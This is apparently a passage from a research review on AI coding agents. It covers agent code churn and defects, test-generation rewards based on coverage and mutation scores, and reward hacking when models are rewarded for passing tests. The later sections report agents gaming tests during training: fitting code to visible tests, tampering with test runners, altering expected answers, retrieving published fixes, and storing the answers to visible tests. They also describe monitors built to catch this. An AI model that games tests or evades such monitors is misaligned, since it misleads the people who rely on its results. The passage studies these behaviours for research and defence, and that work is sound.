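The advantage of agent code in the earlier study built up mostly after the first two weeks, so a two-week churn measure like GitClear's would miss most of it. Within 14 days of the merge, 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines had changed, compared with 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's, with each pull request weighted equally. Some of Devin's early churn also came from continuing unfinished work. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 continued the original task or were the next in a planned series.

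### Forecasting which files will change

Change history seems to remain informative for files that agents have edited. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict at merge time whether anyone would later change such a file. A model that used only the file's size and how many times it had changed in the previous three months had an AUC of 0.78, while models that used the words in the code reached about 0.70. They tested every model on repositories that were not used to fit it.

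This agrees with the finding in Apache projects that recent activity predicts defects better than the state of the code does. But the test was fairly easy, because a file counted as changed if any later commit touched it, as happened to four in five files, and long files have more places to edit.

The models were much worse at identifying which lines would change. Of the 10% of lines that the text model ranked highest in each file, 37% later changed, compared with 30% of lines picked at random and 40% of the longest lines. The models were also poor at predicting when a file would change. The number of recent changes was again the most useful feature, while the author's earlier pull requests and the share of them that had merged ranked fifth and sixth of eight. This history could help a reviewer choose which files to read, but it is little help in choosing where to look within them.

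A model that forecasts modifications doesn't necessarily forecast defects, because people also change code to add features, tidy it or adapt it to a new library. In the later study, Rahman and colleagues had three language models classify the purpose of 5,303 commits that modified the tracked lines. After correcting for the models' errors, they estimated that 24% of the commits fixed a defect, whether supervised agents, Devin or people had written the modified code. A line that nobody changes may also contain an undiscovered bug.

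### Do agents introduce more bugs?

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ to check which of their 4,550 pull requests had introduced a bug. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In every part, agent pull requests contained a bug-inducing commit less often than human ones did, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and very small even there.

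Other studies' findings are less favorable to agents. Xia and Miller followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Rahman and colleagues report that agent code in that study changed at about the same overall rate as human code but needed more bug fixes, with a hazard ratio of 1.49 for bug fixes alone. They also report that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones were followed within 30 days by a pull request that fixed a bug in one of the same files. Kraishan found that no agent's code had more churn than human code, but that teams reverted (undid) Devin's pull requests more often.

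Crude labels could produce results in either direction. One commit in the lingo.dev project restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, so they would pass an automatic check. Its message begins with "fix:", so a keyword rule counts it as a bug fix. Rahman and colleagues found 584 commits that keywords labelled as bug fixes but that all three language models labelled as something else. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the hazard ratio for bug fixes was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, though neither was significant. This shows how much such a result can depend on the labels, but it doesn't refute Xia and Miller, whose own labels agreed closely with human judgement on 100 commits.

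Labeling errors can also hide a real difference between agent and human code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found bug fixes by searching for words such as "fail" and "resolve", and more than half of the commits that their SZZ tool flags are probably false alarms. If such errors are equally common in agent and human code, they make the measured bug rates more similar. With poor labels, we would expect to find almost no difference even if one group's code were clearly worse.

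The choice of tasks also affects these metrics. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 41% of the supervised agents' pull requests and 35% of people's, while new features made up a larger share of Devin's pull requests than of people's. Kamei and colleagues found that bug-fixing commits often introduce new bugs, so agents could have a higher bug rate simply because developers give them more repairs. But Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that the most common tasks for agents in their data were documentation, dependency updates and tests. These rarely break a program's main functions, which would help to explain a low bug rate. Task type could also explain some reverts, since a team may undo a new feature it no longer wants.

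Code review also affects the comparison, because all these bug studies cover only merged code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimate that reviewers merge 84% of Claude Code's pull requests, 43% of Devin's, and about 85% of people's. If reviewers reject more than half of an agent's work, the bug rate of the merged code depends heavily on how good the reviewers are.

A short follow-up period can bias the comparison in favour of agents or humans. Suppose 10 of every 100 agent changes and 10 of every 100 human changes contain a bug. If users find six of the ag"ents' bugs but only three of the humans' bugs in the first month, a 30-day study will report twice as many bugs in agent code, although the totals are equal. The bias would favour agents if their bugs took longer to find. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted fix pull requests, which may miss repairs that developers commit directly. The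 agent that wrote the code made 70% of the fixes to agent code, so agents may record more of their repairs as pull requests.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that the share of agent pull requests with a bug-inducing commit fell significantly between the second and third parts of the period. They suggest that agents or reviewers had improved. But there had been less time to discover bugs in the later pull requests, so the measured share would probably have fallen even without any improvement.

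Some quality problems would cause defects only after the period covered by any of these studies. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues that associates agents with more complex code, and He and colleagues found a similar pattern for Cursor. Complex code may be harder to change correctly years later, but Rahman and colleagues followed some lines for only five months. For code merged in 2025, a large difference in early bug fixes between agent and human code looks unlikely, but a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

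### Would a predictor fitted to human commits still work?

None of the studies above used agent commits to test a defect predictor fitted to human commits. The models in *Will It Survive?* come closest, but they predict modifications rather than defects, and Rahman and colleagues fitted them to files that agents had edited.

A predictor may rank agent commits in the wrong order, or it may rank them correctly but misjudge their overall risk. The second failure seems likely when the predictor relies heavily on commit size. Given the medians that Horikawa and colleagues report, a rule that flags every commit of more than 50 lines would flag over half of Claude Code's commits and under half of people's. The extra warnings are justified if Claude Code's large commits are as risky as people's, but they will waste reviewers' time if those commits are safer, perhaps because they contain more tests.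 AUC within the agent commits would not reveal the misjudged risk, because it depends only on how the commits are ranked.

Predictors that use commit messages may transfer even less well. Horikawa and colleagues trained models to recognise agent commits after removing explicit signs of authorship. A word-count model trained without Claude Code commits recognised them with an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Another model's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer Copilot commits followed a standard template. These models predicted authorship, not defects, but their results show how quickly textual patterns can stop being predictive when the agent or its settings change.

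To test this directly, researchers would fit a defect predictor to a project's human commits from before it adopted agents, then use it to score later human and agent commits from the same months. They would need bug reports checked by hand and at least a year of follow-up. They would compare how well the predictor ranked human and agent commits by risk, and what share of the flagged commits in each group proved defective, with standard errors clustered by repository.

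The main practical difficulty is distinguishing agent commits from human ones. Claude Code and Cursor let users remove the note that credits the agent, and researchers then count the commit as human. Software can't reliably identify these commits. Horikawa and colleagues evaluated detectors with agent commits at their actual share, about 6%. Of the commits flagged by the best detector they ran on their full test set, only a third carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent commits, but nobody can tell how many.

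## What happens when models are trained to raise test coverage and quality scores?

Agents can shift a metric even when nobody rewards them for it. Some researchers train models to write tests and use a metric as the reward, either test coverage or the mutation score (the share of inserted faults that the tests detect). This training usually raises the chosen score, often by a lot, but it is much less clear whether the tests also get better at finding real bugs.

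### From a test suite to a reward

For each training task, the model receives a correct function and writes several test suites for it. A program runs each suite and computes a reward from up to three things: whether the tests run and pass on the correct function, how much of the function they cover, and how many faulty versions of it they detect.

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, began with a coverage reward. A correctly formatted suite earns 1 point, plus its branch coverage (between 0 and 1) if the tests pass. If an assertion fails, the suite loses 1.5 points instead, and if the tests crash, it loses 2. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, based their reward mainly on the mutation score:

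q = 0.2 × (share of tests that pass) + 0.8 × (mutation score)

Suppose a model writes tests for the shipping function from the section on coverage, corrected so that orders of exactly 50 ship for free. The function has four mutants: a wrong normal fee, a nonzero fee for orders that should ship free, a reversed condition, and `>` in place of `>=`. Each call to the function is a separate test, and a test can kill a mutant only if it passes on the corrected function.

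| Suite | Branch coverage | Mutants killed | Coverage reward | Mutation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: calls with 80 and 20, checks nothing | 100% | 0 of 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Strong: calls with 80, 20 and 50, checks all three | 100% | 4 of 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 |
| As strong, but expects an order of 50 to pay 5 | 100% | 3 of 4 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.13 + 0.6 = 0.73 |

The coverage reward is the same for the weak and strong suites, so training on it does not favor the strong one. Assertions are also risky, because a wrong one lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a right one adds nothing. With the mutation reward, even the suite with a mistake scores far higher than the suite that checks nothing.

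### A coverage reward that favoured ordinary cases

Shi and colleagues trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to help choose between programs. Another model writes up to 100 candidate solutions to a problem, and the one that passes the most tests wins. Their argument for rewarding coverage is a formula. If p is the chance that a test's expected answer is right and c is the coverage, passing the test makes a program more likely to be correct when

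p > 1 / (1 + c).

The expected answers have to be right more than two thirds of the time at 50% coverage, but only more than half the time at full coverage. The formula assumes that a test with a correct expected answer always exposes a fault in a branch it runs. In the shipping function, however, correct tests with inputs 80 and 20 run both branches and still miss the faulty `>`.

With the linear coverage reward, the model favoured ordinary cases and overlooked many boundary conditions. Shi and colleagues attribute this to weak incentives at high coverage. The last few branches are usually the hardest to reach, but a linear reward gives no more for them than for the first few. They therefore replaced c in the reward with

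r = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

where α controls how steeply the reward rises near full coverage. If α is 3, for example, 50% coverage earns 0.18 instead of 0.50, and going from 90% to 100% earns 0.27 instead of 0.10. They also increased the reward, and reduced the penalty for failed assertions, on functions that two product metrics rated as complex.

The new curve worked as intended. The table shows its effect on two sets of short Python problems, before the adjustment for complexity was added.

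| | Linear reward | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage, MBPP+ | 89.8% | 96.8% |
| Branch coverage, HumanEval+ | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| Assertions per suite, MBPP+ | 3.75 | 3.08 |
| Assertions per suite, HumanEval+ | 3.64 | 2.75 |

Stronger pressure on coverage came with 18% to 24% fewer assertions. Shi and colleagues noticed that their finished model writes few assertions. They suggest the same reason as the worked example, which is that each extra assertion might fail, so the model writes only as many as it needs for coverage. They regard the missing assertions as redundant, but they didn't measure mutation scores, so some of those assertions may have been useful. Higher branch coverage also doesn't show that the model tests boundary values.

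Training nevertheless made the small model's tests better at choosing programs. GPT-4o-mini solved 71.3% of the MBPP+ problems without selection. Using the small model's tests to choose among GPT-4o-mini's attempts raised this to 73.7% before the small model was trained and 76.9% afterward. Training also improved selection for the three other code-writing models and on the two other benchmarks.

This is evidence that a reward containing coverage can improve tests, but it doesn't show that the coverage part helped. The share of the model's tests that passed on correct MBPP+ code also rose from 40% to 84%, which could explain the whole improvement. Shi and colleagues did not repeat the selection test without the coverage part. They acknowledge that the tests still have limited ability to tell correct code from incorrect code, and suggest adding mutation.

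### Why Ockhamareto gave coverage no weight

Huang and colleagues left coverage out of their reward because they consider it closely correlated with the mutation score but weaker, and because they expect that rewarding it would encourage assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run the code but check almost nothing. They argued this in a single sentence and did not train a model on coverage to test it.

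Their results show that a model can learn to cover more code without a reward for coverage. On a benchmark of 2,126 Python library functions, the mutation reward and the additions described below raised branch coverage from 20.5% to 62.7%, since tests can kill mutants only in code they run.

### Rewards for catching inserted faults

The simplest mutation reward gives the whole suite one score, which doesn't show how much each test contributed. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the model write one test at a time and rewarded each test only for killing mutants that no earlier test had killed. A passing test that killed no new mutants incurred a penalty, which grew as the suite got longer. Tests also received a bonus for specific assertions, such as checks for an exact value, but the bonus was capped so that the model couldn't keep raising its reward by adding more of them.

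On HumanEval+, the full method killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests. Without the focus on new mutants, the share killed fell to 65.1%, and without the penalty, the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

Ockhamareto writes the whole suite at once but credits each test for the mutants it was the first to kill. A suite also earns a bonus unless another attempt at the same function is at least as good on both quality and number of tests, and better on at least one. TestSmith uses both automatic mutants and bugs written by a language model, including boundary mistakes and incomplete handling of cases. It penalises tests that fail on correct code.

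| Method | Benchmark | Baseline mutation score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST-RL | HumanEval+ | 45.5% | 74.0% |
| MIST-RL | MBPP+ | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Ockhamareto | Library functions | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| TestSmith | 500 held-out problems | 75.0% | 100% |

The rows aren't comparable because the functions and mutants differ. Zhu and colleagues started training MIST-RL from its baseline, CodeRM-8B, a model already specialised in writing tests. Ockhamareto started from a general model with 4 billion parameters. Part of its gain came from learning to write working tests, since a suite that didn't run scored zero and the share of its tests that passed on correct code rose from 28% to 69%.

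### Does a mutation score used as the reward still show fault detection?

After training, the mutation score still measures how many mutants the tests catch, but it may be a worse guide to how well they catch real bugs, because a model could specialise in the alterations that the mutation tool makes. The tool in MIST-RL makes six kinds, such as replacing a plus with a minus or changing a constant. None of them reproduces the bug that results when a developer forgets to check for an empty basket.

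Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, from a benchmark that replaced the mutants with incorrect programs people had submitted to programming contests. They had trained their model only on mutants, but its tests rejected 44.6% of these programs, up from 11.6%. This 33-point gain is nearly as large as the 35-point gain on mutants of library functions, so what the model learned from mutants carried over to human mistakes, at least in short contest programs.

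A simpler version, trained on q alone, did worse. It killed more mutants of library functions than the untrained model (18.9% against 14.5%) but rejected fewer of the incorrect contest programs (10.0% against 11.6%). The drop is small, but this version also did not improve the mutation score on the three other benchmarks. It probably generalised poorly to new kinds of code rather than exploiting the mutants.

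When Zhu and colleagues tested their model on choosing between programs for the 164 HumanEval+ problems, the gain was much smaller than the rise in mutation score.

| Model writing the tests | Mutants killed | Problems solved, choosing from 10 programs | Problems solved, choosing from 20 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 45.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| MIST-RL | 74.0% | 48.8% | 62.8% |

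Raising the mutation score by 28.5 points led to five more solved problems with 10 candidates and two more with 20. Qwen3-14B, a larger general model, killed more mutants than CodeRM-8B but chose correct programs less often. One possible reason is that many wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs, so even a weak test suite rejects them and catching subtle mutants adds little.

TestSmith's mutation score of 100% is also a problem because its benchmark can't measure further improvement in that score. TestSmith's Pass@5, which usually means the share of problems where at least one of five attempts succeeds, rose from 56.5% to only 74.2%. The mutation score presumably leaves out suites that failed on correct code, so a perfect score doesn't mean the model writes a good suite for every function.

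Ockhamareto also has a problem with wrong expected answers, and its reward gives passing tests a weight of only 0.2. Huang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. After training, the larger model had a higher mutation score than the smaller one (61.0% against 49.9%), but fewer of its tests passed on correct code (60% against 69%), so four in ten would raise a false alarm. This may be because the larger model tried more difficult cases and got more of the answers wrong. It still did better on both measures than it had before training.

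A developer could discard the failing tests, but only if the code is known to be correct. All these execution-based rewards rely on the function being tested to be correct, which is a reasonable assumption in training. In use, the function may contain the bug that the tests should find. A model trained to write passing tests could then assert the faulty output, as models in the study by Zhao and colleagues did when writing tests from buggy code. Testing the trained models on buggy functions, with a separate description of what each function should do, would show whether the training makes this problem worse.

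### Rewards for tests that look right

Running every suite against dozens of mutants is slow, so some researchers score the text of a test without running it. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) used this approach to train Codex, an early OpenAI code model, to write C# tests. They describe the method, RLSQM (reinforcement learning from static quality metrics), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*. A test scored −1 if its syntax was wrong, 0 if the syntax was right but it lacked a desired property, and 1 if it had the property. When they rewarded several properties together, they added the scores.

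Before training, 31% of the model's tests contained no assertion and 37% never called the function they were supposed to test. Training increased the share with assertions by up to 23.2 percentage points and the share that called the function by up to 17.9.

When Steenhoek and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model, it produced repetitive assertions or comments, or empty tests. This is a clear case of a quality reward producing bad tests, although they describe it as unstable training and don't say how much of the bad output raised the reward. They avoided the problem by first training the model on a filtered set of good examples. They also penalized it for moving too far from that starting point, and stopped when scores on held-out data were best.

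Even the stable version rewards a test's form more than its ability to catch faults. A test that calls the shipping function with 80 would score 2, for containing an assertion and calling the function, whether it asserts that the fee is not null or that the fee is 900. Steenhoek and colleagues left test passing and coverage to future work, so their results show that the tests looked better but don't show whether they caught more faults.

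### Coverage rewards for hardware

Before a chip goes into production, engineers simulate its design and feed it input signals from a program called a testbench. Verification engineers set the coverage level that a testbench must reach, and a 2020 study cited in *CHORUS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had already used coverage as an RL reward. *CHORUS* uses a reward of 1 plus coverage for a testbench that runs, and 0 for one that doesn't. Over 83 hardware projects, RL raised the share of attempts that met the engineers' coverage targets from 69.2% to 85.5%, and combining several trained models raised it to 88.0%.

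*CovR* (Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda, 2026) gives a reward of 0.02 for the right format, another 0.13 if the testbench runs, and up to 0.85 for coverage. The coverage score is the average of five kinds of coverage, including lines, branches and toggles (whether each signal has switched between 0 and 1).

The main difference from software is that both groups trained their models to write only the inputs. A separate reference model or set of assertions checks the outputs, so the trained model can't gain coverage by neglecting the checks. Fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, also doesn't need the input generator to write checks, because a crash is a visible failure. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend coverage as a secondary reward, especially for fuzzing, and the results of running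 the code as the main one.

Coverage can reveal serious gaps in hardware tests. One circuit that Zhang and colleagues studied finds edges in images and needs nine valid pixels in a row to start its calculation. A testbench switched the "valid" signal off after each pixel, which reset the count. The test ran without errors, but the calculation never started, and the coverage report showed that the outputs had never changed.

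However, more coverage doesn't help much if the checker is poor. Abdelatty and colleagues used their trained model to supply the inputs for two complete verification systems. Average coverage rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of runs that detected all ten inserted faults rose by only 1.2 points. The second measure is strict, since a system that went from catching five faults to nine would show no improvement.

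The share of runs that passed on the fault-free design also fell, by 4.5 points on average. Abdelatty and colleagues conclude, giving an example, that the new inputs exposed mistakes in the automatically generated reference models. If this usually explains the failures, higher coverage helped find errors in those models. Zhang and colleagues did not measure bug detection and leave it to future work.

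### Has training been shown to make coverage less valid?

Researchers expect coverage to become a less valid measure when models are trained to raise it, but they have not yet shown that this happens. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without a coverage reward and compared how many real bugs their tests caught. The drop in assertions in CVeDRL is the most direct sign of a problem, but nobody knows whether the missing assertions would have caught any bugs. The hardware result shows that coverage can rise much faster than fault detection, but it comes from comparing different input generators, not one model before and after training.

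Masud and colleagues recommend making the missing measurements by checking during training whether the reward and the real outcome diverge, and by testing each part of the reward against that outcome. For coverage, this means counting how many real bugs the tests catch at several points in training. If coverage keeps rising after that number levels off or falls, rewarding coverage is no longer helping the tests catch more bugs.

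The expectation is still reasonable, because a test suite can reach full coverage without checking anything. The models trained on coverage here had at most 8 billion parameters, and a more capable model might learn to do this more easily. Mutation rewards have better evidence behind them, since one improved detection of human mistakes, but anyone who uses them should judge the tests on bugs from a different source.

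## What happens when models are rewarded for passing tests?

Coding agents usually learn from existing tests. The agent changes the program and earns a reward if the tests pass. This works well enough that large training runs depend on it. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes a model whose score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning, most of it on code. But agents earn the same reward when a wrong fix happens to pass, or when they look up the answer instead of working it out.

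### From a merged pull request to a reward

Suppose a shop's developers once merged a pull request that changed `>` to `>=` in the shipping function from the section on coverage, and that added a test that an order of exactly 50 ships for free. *The Verification Horizon* explains how the Qwen Team turns such a pull request into a training task:

1. A program separates the fix from the new tests and restores the repository to its state before the fix.
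2. It checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the code with the original fix.
3. The agent receives the old code and a description of the problem, and submits a change.
4. The program adds the tests and runs them. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

Xiaomi's team also runs older tests that should pass both before and after the fix, to catch changes that break something else. It repeats the checks eight times to exclude tests whose results vary by chance. If the pull request has no adequate bug report, a language model writes the description from the original fix.

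Step 2 shows only that the tests can distinguish the original fix from no fix, and an agent may submit something else. If it changes the condition to `total > 49`, the new test passes but an order of 49.50 now ships for free, which makes this a false pass. A false failure occurs when a correct change fails the tests. Suppose the original developer also moved the limit of 50 into a constant, `FREE_LIMIT`, and the test uses that constant. An agent that only writes `>=` has fixed the bug, but the test crashes because the constant doesn't exist.

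A false pass makes the model more likely to repeat a wrong fix. False failures mostly waste effort, but if they make a task impossible to pass honestly, the task rewards only cheating. In the version of RL described in the first section, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If eight attempts at a task all fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. But if seven correct fixes fail and the eighth attempt finds the original fix and copies its constant, the copy scores +0.875 and each correct fix scores −0.125.

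### How often are the tests wrong?

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks built in this way from open-source Python projects. Experts screened it for unfair tests in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name missing from the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one. OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the rate in the whole benchmark may be much lower, but the flawed tasks found in this check make up 16% of the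 500.

The Qwen Team also found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be badly specified. To filter out such tasks, the team had a model explore each task's repository and judge whether the description was clear and whether the tests matched it. Compared with human labels, this model's judgments had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91% for clarity and 81% for whether the tests matched. Training on the tasks that passed improved results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

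False passes are harder to find because a passing patch looks like a success. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for them by running passing patches from three public training sets alongside the original fixes on new inputs.

| Training set | Passing patches checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
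| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

In SWE-smith, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the original fix on a case that the task described, but many of the differences were harmless, such as output in a different order. Language models made the final judgement on which patches were wrong. The share judged wrong ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how two reviews by different models are combined. Some of the wrong fixes handled only the inputs used in the tests, and one removed security checks from a login service.

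A few per cent of wrong rewards may do little harm. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed held-out performance by only 0.20 percentage points. The risk is greater if a model learns to look for weak tests. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, it succeeded on an average of 57.8% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 22.4% for the older Sonnet 4. These rates count a passing patch as a success if its behaviour differs in any way from that of the original fix. Both models could also see part of that fix, which an agent in training could not. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of the fix, it succeeded on 32.0% of tasks, or 10.2% counting only differences on cases described in the task.

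Asking a model to write better tests does not reliably solve the problem. In Rajan's first experiments, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the original fix, so they would have replaced false passes with false failures. A model judging the repairs reported success on seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan got much better results by keeping only tests that passed on the original fix and failed on the wrong patch, which produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

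### Shortcuts in the Qwen experiments

An agent can also pass by finding the published fix or interfering with the tests. The Qwen Team removed later project history from its training tasks, blocked internet access where a task didn't need it, and then ran an automated review of what its agents did.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
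| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Interfering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up fixes elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The correlations between these behaviours and success were all weak, from −0.11 to +0.05. The Qwen Team concludes that its precautions had removed most of the advantage of the older shortcuts, and that retrieving solutions was the main remaining problem. But agents may resort to shortcuts when they are stuck, which would make the shortcuts look less useful than they are. Training also compares attempts at the same task, so if honest attempts at a hard task pass 10% of the time and attempts that interfere with the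 tests pass 40%, training will reinforce the interference, even though 40% is well below the overall average pass rate.

When the team trained a model on test results alone, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes used shortcuts. Late in training, the rate of passes without a detected shortcut fell sharply.

To prevent this, the team added a monitor that compares each attempt's commands, network use and edits with a list of suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. After each stage of training, another agent reviews a sample of attempts, including some that passed. New shortcuts that recur go on the list. The table compares models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. The last column is the sum of clean and flagged passes.

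| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The overall pass rate fell by almost eight points, so anyone choosing between the two models on test results alone would have picked the one that took more shortcuts.

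The rise in clean passes is harder to interpret, because the monitor used in training also decides which passes count as clean. A model could raise its clean score by learning a shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list. A flagged pass also doesn't show that the model needed the shortcut, so the unmonitored model might have been able to solve anywhere from 40% of the tasks without shortcuts, if it needed every one it used, to 69%, if it needed none. The monitored model's 61% lies within that range, so although the monitor clearly changed how the model passes tests, these figures don't show whether it made the model better at programming. The late fall in clean passes is also ambiguous, since the model may have started looking up answers that it could have worked out. Running both models without access to the published fixes or the tests would give a clearer answer.

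### Penalties, sealed environments and graded work

Any monitor misses some cheating, and this matters more on tasks the model rarely solves honestly. Suppose passing the tests gives a reward of 1, a shortcut always passes, and the monitor catches the shortcut 80% of the time and removes the reward. The average reward for the shortcut is then 0.2. Honest work averages 0.5 on a task the model solves half the time, but only 0.1 on a task it solves one time in ten. Hard tasks therefore need a more accurate monitor or a negative reward for detected cheating.

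Trainers can also discard flagged attempts, so the model learns nothing from them directly. Researchers compared discarding with penalties on a small Qwen model trained on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. With no countermeasure, the model came to exploit the loophole in about 79% of its answers. Penalties prevented this more reliably than discarding, but penalties from an inaccurate monitor also did more damage to the model's programming, probably because they punished honest answers. With a perfectly accurate monitor, neither approach reduced performance. Each setting had only three runs, and the results varied a lot between them.

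Xiaomi's team tried to remove the shortcuts before training began. It deleted files and later history that could reveal a fix, cut off access to published solutions, and had an agent search for other ways to cheat. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and the team continued until the agent found none. For most coding tasks, a second agent examined the attempts together during training and reset the reward of confirmed cheats to zero. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, though this figure excludes any cheating the second agent missed.

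In the first section's example of eight attempts, an honest repair and a cheat both passed, and each scored +0.75. If the grading agent confirms the cheat, the cheat's reward drops to 0 and the average reward falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The repair then scores +0.875 and the cheat −0.125.

The same agent also ranks honest passes by quality, for instance by whether a patch changes more than it needs to. It gives each passing attempt a quality factor f between 0 and 1. The algorithm multiplies the attempt's score A by f, and then by

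λ = ΣA / ΣfA,

which restores the total credit for passing attempts. If both passes in the example are honest and their factors are 1 and 0.5, λ is 1.33, and the scores change from 0.75 each to 1.0 and 0.5. A failing attempt never gains from this, however tidy its code.

Xiaomi's team trained its smaller model with and without this grading. Without it, attempts grew much longer and the pass rate stopped improving sooner. The model also increasingly added code for situations that might never arise, suppressed errors and loosened validation, all of which can help a patch pass the tests while making the program harder to maintain. With grading, the patches tended to be smaller and to stay within the task. This is the best evidence here that a test reward alone worsens code in ways the tests don't measure, although it comes from Xiaomi's own audits.

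### Does SpecBench measure cheating?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger jobs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could repeatedly run visible tests that each check one feature. Their programs were then run on hidden tests that combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The written specification already requires such combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

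Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, and giving agents more time did not reliably close them.

*SpecBench* states in its abstract that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives about 27 points and specifies that this is growth in the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. The figure therefore describes bad cases, though the average gap also rose. Code size only weakly predicts the gap in any particular run (R² = 0.21), since some small programs have features that are hard to combine and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

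A gap can also appear without gaming. Suppose an honest programmer's code handles each feature correctly in 90% of new situations. A test of one feature then passes 90% of the time, while a test that combines three features passes 73% of the time (0.9³), a gap of 17 points. The gap would be wider in a larger program with more features to combine.

In a typical failure, one agent wrote separate code for each database feature and passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts did not share information. Zhao and colleagues agree that this was not deliberate, and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Laidlaw and colleagues count optimising a proxy as reward hacking only if it makes the true result worse than ordinary behaviour would, so an incomplete database is not enough to qualify.

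One case does fit that definition. In a run meant to produce a C compiler, an agent wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another attempt stored the answers to the visible tests instead, and passed 97% of them but none of the hidden ones. The program managing the run chose the second attempt because it ranked attempts by their visible score.

Showing agents tests of the combinations had mixed effects on the gap between visible and hidden scores, which suggests that a lack of such tests was not the only reason agents failed. On the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though part of that drop may have come from a lower visible score, because the added tests were harder. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. If the compiler's visible score was already close to the maximum, most of the increase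 must have come from a lower hidden score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests placed conflicting requirements on closely connected code.

The gap is a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but a poor measure of cheating. Researchers could measure the effect of the visible tests by having the same agents build the same programs without them and comparing the hidden scores. If the agents scored higher without the visible tests, optimising for those tests would be making the programs worse.

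### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Hidden tests measure only what code does, but maintainers also care how it is written. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR published a study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. The AI-written patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches.

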